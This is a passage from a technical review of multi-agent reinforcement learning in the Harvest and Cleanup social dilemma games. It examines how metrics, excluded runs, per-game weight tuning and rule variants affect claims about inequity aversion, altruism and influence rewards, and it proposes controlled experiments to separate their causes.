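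The human results suggest that both games are missing a way for agents to reward each other. People preferred rewarding to punishing, most strongly when cooperation meant contributing. In the standard games, agents can sanction each other only with fines, which people use less readily in public goods dilemmas. The agents that Yang and colleagues trained to pay one another in Cleanup did much better than guilty agents.

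### What the scores leave out

Part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure success. Collective return is the number of apples the agents eat minus the fines from hitting each other. Suppose one Harvest group eats 490 apples without firing a shot, while another eats 1,000 apples but loses 510 points to fines from ten hits. Both groups score 490, although the second kept far more apples growing. Hughes and colleagues plotted apples eaten separately, and without that plot one couldn't tell that envy protected the apples while fines consumed much of the reward. If a study reported only collective return, envy could look like a failure in Harvest.

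The total also doesn't show which players gave up reward to produce it. When people play Cleanup, individual and group interests conflict. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, players who cleaned more than the rest of their group got about 0.97 fewer apples than the rest for each extra unit of contribution. Groups whose average contribution was one unit higher ate about 3.69 more apples per person. These are correlations, but they show how a group can have a high total while the players who clean more get fewer apples than the others.

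Equality scores read alone are misleading in the other direction, because agents can share a resource equally while depleting it. The inequity-averse pairs in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* scored 0.93 for equality in Harvest, but had eaten nearly every apple on the map by the end of the episode.

Which method performs best can depend on the measure used. Mohamed and colleagues chose settings for each method twice, once by collective return and once by Nash welfare, which drops sharply if any agent is left with nothing. Across all the settings they tried in Cleanup, the method with the highest collective return used the other agents' true rewards, while the method with the highest Nash welfare used estimates of them. Taken alone, the two rankings would lead to opposite conclusions about whether agents need to know each other's rewards.

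Total reward can also be low because either too few or too many agents are cleaning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to control ten Cleanup agents and revised them after seeing the results. Total reward is highest with an intermediate number of cleaners. Having too few lowers sustainability because the apples run out early, and having too many lowers equality because the cleaners sacrifice reward while others harvest.

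Some models were given only the average reward per agent, while others were also given measures such as equality and sustainability. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised total reward by 54% for one model and 20% for the other. They made almost no difference in Gathering, an apple game with no river to clean, where Gallego argues that the reward alone is enough to show what to correct. The percentages are rough because each condition had only three independent runs and the ranges in Cleanup overlap. Still, a researcher who tunes a social reward by collective return alone lacks the same information as the models that were given only the reward.

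### Runs that researchers dropped

Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to eat, and they report that Hughes and colleagues did the same. The rule is sensible, but it makes the Harvest scores harder to compare with other scores.

Nobody can tell how often each method produced the excluded runs, in which an agent didn't eat. Suppose a method scores 600 when all five agents eat and 1,000 when one doesn't, and that one agent doesn't eat in two of its five runs. Its average is 760 across all five runs and 600 after the exclusion. If another method never produces non-eaters, the exclusion makes the comparison fairer. But it also hides that the first method often leaves an agent unable to feed itself, which matters if the added reward caused this.

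The rule also applies only to Harvest, so the two games have different standards for a valid run. In Cleanup, an agent that eats nothing may be doing all the cleaning, so dropping runs with such an agent would remove some of the groups that had solved the game.

Later studies of altruism kept runs that the 2018 rule might have removed as failures to learn. One agent ate most of the apples in Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent Harvest groups, and McKee and colleagues' altruists in HarvestPatch were also very unequal. The claim that altruism works in Harvest therefore depends partly on whether an agent that leaves all the apples to others is cooperating or has simply failed to eat.

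### Weights tuned for each game

Most of these studies tuned the strength of a reward separately for each game. This makes it easier for a reward to carry over between games, but it can also inflate the result. If 100 settings were equally good, and chance moved each one's measured average by about 50 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring one would look about 125 points better than it was. With ten settings, the error would be about 77 points. A method with more settings to search, or a game where researchers tried more settings, therefore gets an advantage unrelated to cooperation.

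Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by retraining their chosen settings on eight new random seeds. Jaques and colleagues compared the five best settings of each method as well as the single best, and the influence agents led in both comparisons. This makes it less likely that one lucky setting produced the result, although they still chose all five for their high scores.

McKee and colleagues tuned the weight on SVO using pure altruists and then applied it to all agents, but the same weight is a weaker incentive for an agent with a 45° target. If the formula measures angles in radians, an agent that takes all the apples in Cleanup is 0.785 radians from a 45° target and 1.571 from a 90° target. At a weight of 0.1, the 45° agent loses 0.079 reward per step and can make up for it with one apple every 13 steps. The altruist, whose target is 90°, loses twice as much and needs an apple about every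 6 steps. The 45° populations may therefore have done poorly in Cleanup partly because the weight was too small for them, and not only because their target was too selfish.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, did keep the inequity weights fixed. They used 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, the best pair from 2018, in a prisoner's dilemma, a game about collecting coins, and a version of Harvest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalties failed to produce cooperation. With the payoffs they used, it is easy to see why:

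| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate, no penalties | −1 | −3 |
| You defect, no penalties | 0 | −2 |
| You cooperate, with penalties | −1 | −18 |
| You defect, with penalties | −0.15 | −2 |

Guilt subtracts only 0.15 from the reward of an agent that exploits a cooperator, while envy subtracts 15 from the cooperator's reward. Defection remains the better choice whether the other agent cooperates or defects, and by a much larger margin when the other agent defects. A guilt weight above 1/3 would at least have made mutual cooperation stable.

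Multiplying every payoff in this table by 10 would also multiply the penalties by 10 and leave the better choice unchanged, although Altmann and colleagues present inequity aversion as sensitive to the size of the rewards. The problem in the prisoner's dilemma is the weights, which were the best ones for smoothed rewards in two particular games. There is no reason to expect them to suit a game where agents compare single payoffs.

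The relative strength of other social rewards depends heavily on how much agents earn. If every agent earns twice as much, the SVO penalty of McKee and colleagues is half as large relative to the reward from apples. The influence reward doesn't depend on apples at all. A fixed weight on either is therefore a weaker incentive in a game where agents earn more, which may be one reason the searches settled on larger weights for both in Harvest than in Cleanup.

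### Different games under the same names

Researchers have changed the rules of both games so often that "Harvest" in one paper may be a different dilemma from "Harvest" in another. These are four of the versions:

| Study | Game | Agents | View | Steps | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Both | 5 | 15 × 15 cells | 1,000 | Fines the target 50, each hit costs 1 |
| Mohamed and colleagues (main experiments) | Both | 5 in Cleanup, 7 in Harvest | Whole map or 15 × 15 cells | 1,000 | Fines the target 50, costs 1 (Harvest) |
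| Altmann and colleagues | Harvest | 12 | 7 × 7 cells | 250 | Removes the target for 25 steps, no fine |
| Gallego | Cleanup | 10 | Whole map | 1,000 | Fines the target 50, costs 1, removes the target for 25 steps |

Small differences in how the papers word the rules can matter too. Hughes and colleagues don't penalize a shot that misses, while Jaques and colleagues describe a penalty of 1 every time an agent fires the beam, which means agents lose more reward while learning to aim.

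In the Harvest game of Altmann and colleagues, a hit removes the target for 25 steps instead of fining it. A target that would have eaten an apple every ten steps loses two or three apples, compared with a fine worth 50. Removal also reduces the attacker's envy more slowly. With the smoothing assumed earlier, a fine lowers the target's smoothed reward from 10 to −40 at once, while removal lowers it from 10 to about 2 over 25 steps. Agents should therefore find it much harder to learn from envy in this version.

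Removal can still protect the apples, since an agent that is out of play can't eat. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) describes how learners in this kind of Harvest first strip the map, then learn to use the beam on one another, and finally harvest sustainably because fewer agents are active. None of them has learned restraint. A good sustainability score is even weaker evidence of cooperation with a removal beam than with fines, because removals, unlike fines, don't show up in the collective return.

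**Cleaning that costs 1.** Cleaning is free in the 2018 game, apart from the time it takes. In Gallego's version, an agent pays 1 to fire the cleaning beam. To see how much this changes, suppose that clearing one cell of waste yields $g$ extra apples, which all $N$ agents share equally. The cleaner misses $t$ apples while it is away from the orchard and pays $c$ for the shot. A benevolent agent that gives each other agent's reward a weight of $w$ cleans if

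$$w > \frac{t + c - g/N}{(N-1)\,g/N}.$$

With five agents and the invented values $g = 2.5$ and $t = 0.75$, each agent gets half an apple from the cleared cell. If the game deducts nothing for cleaning, the cleaner has a net loss of 0.25 and the others gain 2 in total, so the required weight is 0.125. If the game deducts 1, the cleaner loses 1.25 and the required weight is 0.625. An altruistic reward with a weight of 0.5 would therefore get the river cleaned in the first version of Cleanup but not in the second.

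The penalty for firing the cleaning beam also makes cleaning harder to discover. Gallego's Cleanup has nine actions, so an agent that picks them at random fires the beam about 111 times in an episode. In the 2018 game, those shots carry no penalty and sometimes clear waste. With a penalty of 1 per shot, the agent loses about 111 points before it has seen any benefit, and policy-gradient training would lead it to stop firing. Gallego trained a simple baseline learner with extra rewards for cooperating, and it ended with a total of about −160 per episode.

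Guilt would also work differently. Losing 1 reward by firing the cleaning beam immediately lowers an agent's smoothed reward and its lead over the others. For an agent ahead of all the others, this reduces the guilt penalty over the following steps by a total of about 14.5 times the guilt weight, by the same calculation as for eating an apple. Above a weight of about 0.07, this reduction would exceed the 1 reward lost, so the agent would gain from firing the beam even if it cleared nothing. Guilt might then increase cleaning simply because cleaning lowers the agent's own reward.

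The penalty for cleaning can distort the equality score, too. If five agents clean and end at −200 each while five eat and end at 300 each, the group's total is 500 but its equality score is −1.5, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. One of Gallego's comparison methods scored −1.75. Such scores aren't comparable with equality scores from the version without the penalty.

### Tests that would separate the causes

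The most direct approach is to change one feature of a game and leave the rest alone. Each change below would test one row of the first table, and none requires a new kind of agent.

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Start Cleanup with a clean river and a full orchard | Guilt stops helping, because agents learn to free-ride first |
| Have eating pollute the river, which then clears by itself | Guilt helps less and envy helps more, because cooperation is now restraint |
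| Make cleaning take effect 100 steps later | Guilt's lead over selfish learning grows, because an early warning is worth more |
| Give empty spots in Harvest a small chance to regrow | Fewer groups collapse, and a smaller weight on others is enough |
| Put the river beside the orchard | Mixed SVO targets lose their advantage, because agents can switch jobs at no cost |
| Tell every agent how many apples are in the orchard | The influence reward loses much of its advantage in Cleanup |
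| Let the beam in Cleanup hit only agents that haven't cleaned for 100 steps | Envy starts to increase cleaning, because fines now point at shirking |

Some of these changes need a second version of the game for comparison. If the river clears half a cell per step by itself and each apple eaten adds one dirty cell, a group can eat 500 apples in 1,000 steps without making the river dirtier. But this also removes the need for agents to travel to the river or take different roles, so a fair comparison is a game that starts with a clean river and lets agents clean it without leaving the orchard. Moving the river closer also lets cleaners see the apples, so researchers should display the apple count in both versions.

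Changing the delay in the game is also different from delaying the penalty, which is what Hughes and colleagues did. Their test showed that the penalty has to arrive on time, but not whether it helps most when the consequences of defecting come late.

Changing one difference at a time misses effects that depend on a combination of differences. For example, a clean start might matter only when cooperation requires work. If two changes each have a clear effect, the next step is to make both together.

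Researchers should train agents on the same list of weights in every version and publish the results for each weight, not just the best. A reward carries over in the strict sense if the same range of weights works in both games. For SVO angles and influence, researchers should scale the weight to what agents typically earn in each version, so that the same number gives the same incentive. They should also include agents with a larger reward for their own apples only, since that control did surprisingly well in Harvest.

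The number of runs matters because a study with few runs can miss an occasional collapse. In Harvest, one collapsed run in eight probably accounted for the entire average of the inequity-averse agents in 2026. If a method collapses in one run out of eight on average, the chance of observing no collapse is 51% with five runs, 34% with eight, and about 4% with 24.

For each run, the paper should report the apples eaten, the reward lost to fines, the waste cleared and the return of every agent. It should include and label runs in which an agent never eats, so that readers can calculate the averages with and without them.
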